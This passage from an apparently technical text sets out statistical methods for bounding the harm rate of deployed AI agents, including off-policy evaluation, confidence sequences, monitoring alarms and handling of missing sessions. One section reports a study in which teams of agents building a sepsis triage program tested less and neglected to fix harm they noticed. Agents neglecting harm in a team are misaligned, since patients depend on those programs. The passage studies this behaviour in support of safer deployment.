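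More sessions from the same people soon add little information. If the 500 users contributed 100,000 sessions, the effective sample size would be about 4,780, and it can't exceed 500/0.1 = 5,000 however many sessions they add. Uneven use is a bigger problem. If one automated account produced half of the 10,000 sessions and 499 people shared the rest equally, the plain average would have an effective sample size of about 40. The deployer could give that account less weight, but the estimate would then describe a typical user more than a typical session.

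Effective sample size is useful for planning, but it shouldn't replace N in a certificate. Its formula describes only the variance, whereas a bound for rare harm also depends on the number of independent units. A valid approach is to average the harm over each user's sessions and treat the 500 averages as the sample. The table applies Maurer and Pontil's inequality to a measured harm rate of 1%, at 95% confidence, assuming users are independent.

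| Treatment of the 10,000 sessions | Sample size used | Upper error bound, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All independent (wrong) | 10,000 | 0.36 |
| Effective sample size (unproven) | 3,450 | 0.71 |
| One average per user (valid) | 500 | 2.2 |

The standard-deviation term is the same in the last two rows, and nearly all of the difference comes from the 1/N term, which allows for rare kinds of users whom the sample missed. The effect is clearer with the rule of three. Ten thousand independent sessions without harm would limit the harm rate to 0.03%, but 500 users without harm limit the share of users who experience harm only to 0.6%.

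When sessions are linked this way, the harms in the log cluster on a few people. If the 10,000 sessions were independent with a harm rate of 1%, about 91 of the 500 users would have at least one harmful session. With a correlation of 0.1 between sessions from the same user, the same 100 expected harms would fall on about 52 users, if users' tendencies follow a beta distribution (a standard choice for varying probabilities). A count well below 91 therefore suggests that the sessions are linked.

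A lasting difference between users is a hidden variable, like the fault discussed earlier. Treating users as the sampling unit gives a valid bound on the average harm across users, but not on the expected harm to a high-risk user. Bounding that harm requires a state label that includes something about the user's history.

### Shared memory and teams of agents

Shared memory can make sessions dependent even when their users are unrelated. For example, an agent might save a wrong instruction to a file that all later sessions read. Then 10,000 sessions that share one memory could provide only as much information as a single observation. The log may show bursts of similar harms across unrelated users soon after the memory changes.

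The Markov approach still works when sessions share a memory, if the recorded state describes that memory. The single-log bound doesn't require sessions to be independent, because it treats the whole history as one process. But when several sessions run at once and write to the same file, each session's next state depends on the others. The state then has to describe all of them together, which soon produces too many states. A practical alternative is to give each group of users its own copy of the memory and treat each group as one unit. With 50 groups, the deployer has 50 observations, however many sessions the groups contain.

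When several agents work on one task, each agent's surroundings include the other agents, so transition probabilities estimated from an agent working alone may no longer apply. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured how much this can matter. They asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the researchers deliberately chose goals that no program could meet together.

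The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested. It was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer therefore can't use a standard correction to adjust single-agent results for teams.

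Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts, tested the complete program less often and, when they noticed harm, were less likely to try to fix it. In a regression on the sepsis runs, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the regression accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

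All the models came from one company, and the deliberately conflicting goals made differences in judgement especially visible. The experiment still shows that a certificate for one agent doesn't carry over to a team without further evidence. The deployer should log the team as one system and count each team run as one observation, so 30 runs of a nine-agent team provide 30 observations, not 270. Even if none of those runs causes harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is still 9.5%.

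The most reliable fix in the experiment was to have the manager write a safety specification and name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Adopting this fix changes the deployed policy, so the team needs a new log afterwards.

### Sessions missing from the log

Some sessions never reach the log because users opt out of storage or systems crash. Privacy rules also restrict what staff can read. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic reports that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported, and that this made the faults harder to find.

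Suppose 5% of sessions are missing and a share h of the recorded ones did harm. If x is the unknown share of missing sessions that did harm, the true harm rate is

0.95h + 0.05x.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the true rate is known only to within a range 5 percentage points wide. If the recorded rate is 0.1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.095% to 5.095%. A longer log with the same share missing reduces the sampling error in h but does not narrow this range.

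The effect on long-run values can be larger. If up to 5% of the exits from each state are missing, and whether an exit is missing may depend on where it led, each row of P̂ can be wrong by 0.05 in total variation. By the simulation lemma, this adds 0.45 to the error bound in the running example, an amount 56 times the estimated value of ordinary work.

The deployer can't tell from the recorded sessions how many others are missing, and so needs an independent count, such as billing records or a server counter that numbers every session as it starts. Gaps in the numbering then give the missing share, and their timing may suggest a cause. Gaps that coincide with crashes are more worrying than gaps spread evenly over users.

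If the deployer itself dropped sessions at random, with known probabilities, it can weight each recorded session by the inverse of its chance of being kept. The resulting estimate is unbiased, so the missing sessions only reduce precision. If users or faults caused the gap, the deployer needs either more evidence or an assumption. It could assume, for example, that missing sessions are at most ten times as harmful as recorded ones. At a recorded rate of 0.1%, this lowers the upper limit from 5.095% to 0.145%, but the deployer must justify the factor of ten from outside the log.

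Recovering some of the missing sessions is more convincing. If the deployer draws 300 of them at random, with the users' consent where necessary, and finds no harm, then at 95% confidence at most about 1% of the missing sessions were harmful. The missing sessions then add at most about 0.05 percentage points to the overall harm rate, instead of 5. The sample has to be random among all missing sessions, though, and if some users refuse to take part, their sessions remain unchecked and the same problem persists on a smaller scale.

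It is better to avoid the gap. A certificate needs state labels, transitions and harm scores, not the text of conversations. If privacy rules allow it, the deployer can compute these automatically, keep them for every session and delete the text. The labels can't be checked against the text after that, so people need to review a random sample before it is deleted.

### Using one policy's log to evaluate another

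A deployer who splits the log at every update throws away a lot of data, and has none for a policy it hasn't released yet. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy, called the target policy, from the log of another, called the behaviour policy.

The basic tool is the importance ratio, which is the probability that the target policy takes the recorded action in a state divided by the probability that the behaviour policy takes it there. Suppose an agent at a risky step either proceeds, which leads to harm with probability 0.2, or asks the user first, which never leads to harm. The behaviour policy proceeds half the time, so a risky step leads to harm with probability 0.1, as in the running example. The target policy proceeds three quarters of the time, so the ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for proceeding and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for asking. In the log, 10% of risky steps lead to harm, all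 after the agent proceeded. Weighting them by 1.5 gives 15%, the correct rate for the target policy. The higher rate raises the value of ordinary work from 0.0080 to 0.0120.

This works only if the log covers the target policy, meaning that the behaviour policy gives a positive probability to every action the target policy might take in a state. If the old agent never deleted files without asking, its log contains no information about what happens when a new agent does. A log from a model that always picks its most likely response covers almost no policy except that model's own.

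Averaging the ratios in each state helps check coverage. Over a long log, they average 1 when coverage is complete, and 0.9 if the target policy puts 10% of its probability on actions that the behaviour policy never takes. An average far from 1 can also mean that the logged action probabilities are wrong.

Evaluating a whole session by importance weighting requires multiplying the ratios of all its steps. In the extreme case where the ratio is 1.1 at each of 50 steps, the product is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so a single recorded session counts as much as 117 sessions of weight 1. If the ratio at each step is instead 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average squared weight is only 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, and the weighting reduces the effective sample size by about 40%. The range term of a finite-sample bound must still allow for a weight of 117. With ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, the average squared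 weight is about 70,000, and 10,000 sessions are practically worthless.

The Markov assumption avoids this multiplication. If the state contains everything relevant about the past, the deployer needs to correct only the current action. Peng proves this for TD learning from a single log, when the policies are known and no single-step ratio exceeds κ. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of transitions needed is

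κ·H³/(μ_min·ε²) + t_hit,

where μ_min and t_hit now refer to the behaviour policy. The main term grows in proportion to the largest single-step ratio, not to the product over the session. For κ = 1.1, the 100 million transitions in the earlier comparison become 110 million. Peng's lower bound grows in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors. But if the state label omits something that earlier actions changed, single-step ratios give the wrong answer, whereas whole-session ratios remain correct as long as the recorded action probabilities are right.

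If there are only a few action types, the deployer can also adapt the explicit bound. It groups exits by state and action, estimates a row for each pair, and averages the rows using the target policy's action probabilities. This requires enough exits for every action the target policy takes, and the most for actions it takes often, but it doesn't require the behaviour policy's probabilities.

Language models make both approaches harder because each action is a whole piece of text. If the new model gives each of a response's 500 tokens a probability 1.01 times as high as the old model did, the ratio for the whole response is about 145. Grouping responses into types such as "proceeds" and "asks first" keeps the ratios small, but it assumes that responses of the same type lead to the same next states under both models. A new model that asks for confirmation in a more confusing way would break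 this assumption.

When there are too many states to list, the theory needs stronger coverage. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan) assumes that no policy visits any state-action pair more than C₀ times as often as the behaviour policy does at the same step, and that the values of all policies are linear in d known features. The number of independent sessions needed then doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows like C₀⁵·H⁷·d³/ε², where H is the number of steps in a session. Doubling C₀ multiplies that number by 32. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few long sessions can be enough if only a few state variables affect the value, but the sessions must still be independent and Markov.

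To make up for poor coverage, *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposes two interval methods that combine real and simulated sessions. DR-PPI estimates the average value over all starting states and uses weighted real sessions to correct the bias of the simulated ones. CP-Gen gives an interval for one starting state. It trains a simulator on half of the real sessions and uses the other half to estimate how much a real session's total reward tends to differ from a simulated one's. In tests on simulated inventory, robotics and healthcare problems and on hospital records, both methods' intervals consistently covered the true values.

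Mandyam and colleagues prove that the coverage is correct either as the sample grows large or within a small margin for finite samples. But CP-Gen's band can miss rare harm, because it is built to contain the difference for one new session with the stated probability, rather than the average difference. If the simulator misses an outcome that adds 1,000 units of harm in 1% of sessions, a 95% band can exclude those sessions, even though missing them makes the estimated value 10 units too low.

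## Bounds on harm that do not need a Markov model

A deployer who only wants to know how much harm a typical session does can ignore states and transitions and give each session a single score between 0 and 1. Bounds computed from these scores cover less than the sup-norm certificate, but they need fewer assumptions and are often much tighter.

### One session, one observation

Let a session's score be 1 if it did any harm and 0 otherwise. If sessions are independent and come from the same distribution, any standard confidence interval for a mean bounds the expected score of a new session. The model's behavior may depend on the full history of a session, because the interval uses only the final score. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) also judge whole agent runs by their outcomes. They need no Markov assumption within a run, but they assume that runs don't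 affect one another.

Suppose 12 of 10,000 sessions did harm, an observed rate of 0.0012. The exact binomial upper limit is the harm rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing 12 or fewer harmful sessions, which is about 0.0019. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses the same test to certify settings that let a reasoning model stop thinking early. It tests the candidate settings in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first failure, so every test can use the full δ. A deployer could choose between versions of a safety gate in the same way.

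Scores between 0 and 1 need a different interval. On the same data, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.0134 and Maurer and Pontil's gives 0.0030.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive tighter intervals from a game. For each candidate rate m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the true rate is lower. Each session multiplies the money by 1 + λ(m − X), where X is the session's score and λ is the stake. If the true rate is m or higher, no factor has an expected value above 1, so the chance of ending with 20 units or more is at most 5%. The upper limit is the m at which the money reaches 20 units. With λ = 1/2, this limit is 0.0023, close to the exact one. The method also works for scores between 0 and 1.

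When the deployer cares only about the usual starting state, the Markov model gives a looser bound on harm. The table shows how much looser in the running example, assuming that γ = 0.9 means a 10% chance of stopping after each step and that every run starts in ordinary work. It compares the exact binomial limit with the certified level for ordinary work from a single log of the same total length.

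| Total steps | Runs | Harmful runs | Session-level limit | Markov certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 24 | 0.0112 | 0.49 |
| 300,000 | 30,000 | 239 | 0.0089 | 0.0168 |
| 3 million | 300,000 | 2,389 | 0.0082 | 0.0097 |

The true value is 0.0080. The session-level limit is lower at every length, and with 30,000 steps it is the only useful one. It applies to the chance of any harm, which in this example is less than 1% below the expected harm.

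In exchange, the deployer gives up a bound that holds for every state. A session-level bound covers only the usual mix of starting states and may stop holding if that mix changes.

Even without a Markov model, the deployer can bound the harm that follows a chosen state by taking every session that reached the state and scoring only what happened after the first visit. If 300 of the 10,000 sessions reached a risky step and harm followed in 12 of those, the limit on the chance of harm after a first risky step is 6.4%. As with any recorded state, this limit averages over the histories that led there.

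Unfinished sessions have no final score. The cautious choice is to count them as harmful, but if 20 of the 10,000 sessions were unfinished, this would raise the limit from 0.0019 to 0.0043.

The limit also doesn't apply to sessions longer than those recorded. If every recorded session ended by step 50, the scores contain no information about step 51. For discounted harm, the deployer can allow for the worst case after step 50 by adding γ⁵⁰/(1−γ) to the limit, provided no step has a harm score above 1. At γ = 0.9 that adds 0.052, more than six times the value of ordinary work.

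### A bound that allows dependence and drift

Observations are often not independent, and rechecking an ordinary bound raises the chance that it is wrong at least once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a bound with a 10% error rate. When they rechecked it as the data grew from 20 to 1,000 observations, the share of simulations with at least one error soon passed 10%.

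A confidence sequence solves both problems. The version below is simpler than the published ones and suits rare harm. Let Xᵢ be the score of session i, between 0 and 1, and let μᵢ be its expected value given all earlier scores. μᵢ may change from session to session and depend on the past in any way.

First, fix a stake λ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, and give session i the factor

exp(λμᵢ) · (1 − λXᵢ).

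Given the past, the expected value of this factor is exp(λμᵢ)·(1 − λμᵢ), which is at most 1 because 1 − x never exceeds exp(−x).

W_t is the product of the factors from the first t sessions, with W₀ = 1. It is never negative, and its expected next value given the past is at most its current value, which makes it a nonnegative supermartingale.

Ville's inequality then limits how high W_t can ever go:

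P(W_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) describes it as Markov's inequality extended from a single time to an infinite horizon. We can prove it by stopping the process when it first reaches 1/δ, or at some final time T if it hasn't done so by then. The expected value of the stopped process is still at most 1. Its value is at least 1/δ whenever the process has reached that level, so the probability of reaching it by time T is at most δ, for every T.

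Finally, take logarithms. With probability at least 1−δ, the following holds for all t at once:

(μ₁ + … + μ_t)/t < [ log(1/δ) − Σ log(1 − λXᵢ) ] / (λt).

The left side is the running average of conditional expected harm. With λ = 1/2, each harmful session contributes log 2 to the sum, so 12 harmful sessions in 10,000 give a bound of (2.996 + 8.318)/5,000, or about 0.0023.

A single stake works well only for some sample sizes. With λ = 1/2 each harm counts as 1.39 harms however long the log grows, so the limit never gets closer than 39% above the observed rate. Smaller stakes avoid this but do worse at first. The deployer can instead average the processes for several stakes, which again gives a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. For equal weights on the stakes 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and S harmful sessions so far, the upper limit u solves

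(1/5) · Σ exp(λtu) · (1−λ)^S = 1/δ,

where the sum runs over the five stakes. This gives 0.0026 in the example. In a very long log, the limit comes within 3% of the observed rate.

In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove a more general result with both an upper and a lower limit. Their interval widens with the squared errors made in predicting each score from earlier ones, so better predictions narrow it. Chugg and Ramdas (2025) give a formula in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* that was tighter in most of their experiments. It is looser here because it adds a large penalty for outcomes that looked unlikely from past data, as every rare harm does. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) use a confidence sequence for independent yes-or-no outcomes with a fixed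 rate. It gives equal weight to all rates from 0 to 1, most of which are far too high for rare harm.

| Method | 95% upper limit | Valid at every look | Allows dependence and drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.0019 | No | No |
| Five stakes, as above | 0.0026 | Yes | Yes |
| Usama and Qadir | 0.0035 | Yes | No |
| Howard and colleagues, closed form | 0.0042 | Yes | Yes |
| Chugg and Ramdas, closed form | 0.0048 | Yes | Yes |

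Dropping independence and allowing constant rechecking therefore roughly doubles the margin above the observed rate, from 0.0007 to 0.0014.

If the rate can drift, the stake λ has to stay the same from session to session. Otherwise, the unknown in the formula would be an average of the μᵢ that gives more weight to sessions with larger stakes. Chugg and Ramdas simulated outcomes whose rate fell from 0.8 to 0.2 after the first tenth of the data. Their confidence sequence and the one by Howard and colleagues followed the running average. An interval by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which assumes a constant mean and changes its weights over time, did not follow it.

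### What the running average leaves open

In the preceding section, 500 users contributed 10,000 sessions with a harm rate of 1%. Treating each user as one observation gave an error bound of 2.2 percentage points, whereas the five-stake sequence gives 0.33 points. Both bounds are valid, even though the sequence makes no allowance for dependence between sessions. The user-level bound covers the average harm for the population from which the 500 users came, while the sequence covers the average risk in these particular sessions, with these users, given what had happened before each session.

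For the same reason, the bound applies only to the logged period. Even knowing every past μᵢ exactly would not determine the next one. A running average of at most 0.0026 over 10,000 sessions is compatible with no risk in the first half and a rate of 0.0052 in the second.

To turn the bound into a forecast, the deployer needs an assumption from outside the log. For example, assuming that average harm next month will be at most 1.5 times the logged average gives a forecast limit of 0.0039. A planned change to the model, prompt or user group would be a reason to raise this factor or to issue no forecast.

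If sessions overlap in time, the deployer can number them by starting time, but it then has to compute the bound from only the sessions before the first unfinished one. Skipping slow sessions could leave out the harmful ones.

### Withdrawing a certificate

Suppose the certificate is for average harm of at most 0.003 per session, and the deployer recomputes the upper limit after every session and withdraws the certificate whenever the limit exceeds 0.003. With the five-stake sequence, the certificate can take effect after 1,850 sessions without harm. If the deployer checked the limit only once, after a number of sessions fixed in advance, about 1,000 would be enough by the 3/N rule.

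If the harm rate then rises, a longer good record means a longer delay before the upper confidence limit shows it, because the old sessions are still in the average. Suppose the rate jumps from 0.0012 to 0.006, twice the permitted rate of 0.003, and harms arrive at their expected pace. After 10,000 sessions at the lower rate, the upper confidence limit passes 0.003 within about 800 more sessions. After 100,000 sessions, it takes about 40,000 more, during which 240 sessions do harm.

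One remedy is to look only at recent sessions. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) draw a random sample from a recent window, have it labelled, and compute an upper bound on the window's average loss. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system hands cases to a person or stops answering, and may then be rolled back or retrained. In their tests on image classifiers, safety violations were near zero. Rare harm would require large samples, since a limit of 0.003 again requires at least about 1,000 labels.

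Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an alternative that needs no window length. The deployer starts a new test of the claim "the harm rate is at most 0.003" at every session and raises an alarm when any test rejects it. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the expected time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ sessions. With δ = 0.00001, that is at least 100,000 sessions.

Each test can be treated as a betting game. To detect a rise to 0.006, a harmful session doubles the gambler's money and a harmless one reduces it by 0.3%. At a true rate of 0.006, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.00116 per session on average, so reaching 100,000 units takes about 11.5/0.00116, or 9,900 sessions. Tracking whichever of these games has the most money gives the cumulative sum chart described earlier, now applied to whole sessions.

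| New harm rate | Sessions before the alarm | Harmful sessions by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0035 | 290,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.006 | 9,900 | 59 |
| 0.012 | 1,500 | 18 |
| 0.03 | 270 | 8 |

These delays are approximate averages for a test tuned to the new rate, so a deployer who doesn't know that rate should expect somewhat longer ones. A rate just above the limit can go unnoticed almost indefinitely. If that is unacceptable, the deployer has to set the alarm level below the rate it can't tolerate.

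The alarm and the withdrawal rule serve different purposes. A certificate should lapse once the upper limit passes 0.003, because the deployer can then no longer show that the policy is safe enough. It should not stay in force until a test rejects, which would be evidence that the policy is not safe enough.

Scoring errors greatly delay the alarm. If the judge misses 30% of harmful sessions, a true rate of 0.006 looks like 0.0042, and the alarm takes about 54,000 sessions instead of 9,900. Also lowering the tested rate by 30% cuts this to about 14,000. Late reports add their lag to the delay, so if users report harm two weeks after it happens and the system handles 1,000 sessions a day, the alarm comes 14,000 sessions later.

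Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm only when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance, so that harmless changes don't trigger it. They applied this to a classifier of handwritten digits, with distorted images and a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits consistently triggered an alarm, although a shift would hardly hinder a person reading them.

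Monitoring within a session can stop some harms before they happen. *CURA* (2026) monitors computer-use agents, which operate software through the screen, for signs of trouble such as unusual effort. Its alarm threshold is calibrated on successful runs to limit the share of them that trigger a false alarm. With that limit set at 10%, it detected 42.3% of failures, at a median of 31 steps before the end of the run. Its guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. A deployer who adds such a monitor therefore still needs a session-level bound, computed from sessions with the monitor running.

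### Simulations, alternatives and updates

Robotics researchers treat whole trials as single observations because hardware trials are expensive. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials. Their method runs a few trials both on the robot and in a matching simulation, and many more in simulation alone. It uses the paired results to correct the average simulated score, just as human review corrected the AI judge's scores. A betting interval around the corrected average needs no model of what happens within a trial. The method needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials for a bound of similar width.

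The saving depends on how well the simulation predicts individual outcomes. If simulated users never trigger the harm that real users do, the correction comes entirely from the real sessions, and the simulated ones can't narrow the bound. Rare harms are the hardest to reproduce, so simulation should help less with them than with success rates.

A deployer may also want to choose between several policies while the data come in. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses importance ratios to compute a confidence sequence for each candidate from another policy's log. Applied to harm, the method removes a candidate once its lower limit exceeds another candidate's upper limit. The candidates share δ equally, and with probability at least 1−δ the best one is never removed. The number of observations needed grows roughly like 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two best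 candidates.

Molitor's method treats each observation as one situation, one action and one outcome. It fits an AI system if the action is a setting chosen at the start of a session, such as one of three system prompts, and the deployer picks the setting at random with known probabilities. It also assumes that each candidate's value stays constant, so unlike the five-stake sequence, it doesn't protect against drift.

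For an update, the deployer could compare the old and new models directly, which requires no harm labels. Usama and Qadir have the developer declare in advance which inputs an update is meant to affect, then measure how often decisions change on all other inputs. On multiple-choice questions, a few hundred to a few thousand samples were enough to certify that updates trained to preserve the old model's decisions changed at most 5% of decisions on those other inputs. But on open-ended chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of responses even when the model stayed the same, and no update could be certified.

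Like the replay comparisons described earlier, even a 5% limit is too coarse to extend a certificate for rare harm to the new model, so the deployer still has to measure that model's harm rate from scratch.

### Comparing the methods

The data requirements below assume 95% confidence. For the session-level methods, L is the harm rate the deployer wants to rule out, and the figures are the minimum number of sessions, which is the number needed if no harm occurs in any of them.

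| Method | What it bounds | Main assumptions | Data needed | Visible signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-norm certificate, simulator | Expected discounted harm from every recorded state | Markov states; faithful simulator; independent draws | At least 1,309 draws per state for the single formula in the example | Earlier steps improve predictions; live transitions differ from simulated ones |
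| Sup-norm certificate, single log | The same, for states listed in advance | Markov states; unchanged policy | Enough visits to every state that matters | New states appear; transition rates differ between weeks |
| Session-level interval | Expected harm of a session from the usual mix of starts | Independent sessions from one distribution; number fixed in advance | 3/L sessions | Harms cluster by user or date; the mix of starts changes |
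| First visit to a state | Average harm after sessions first reach that state | The same | 3/L sessions that reach the state | Harm differs with the route taken to the state |
| Confidence sequence | Average conditional expected harm over the logged sessions | Bounded scores; fixed stakes; no missing sessions | About 5.5/L sessions | Gaps in session numbers; recent harm far above the average |
| Restarted tests | Whether the harm rate has risen above a limit | Prompt and accurate scoring | Depends on the size of the rise | Reports arrive late; audits find missed harms |
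| Real and simulated trials | Average outcome over a chosen set of situations | Real trials drawn at random from that set | Somewhat fewer real trials, if the simulator is good | Paired outcomes often disagree |
| Sequences from another policy's log | Value of each candidate policy | Known action probabilities; constant values | Grows like 1/Δ² | Average importance ratio far from 1 |
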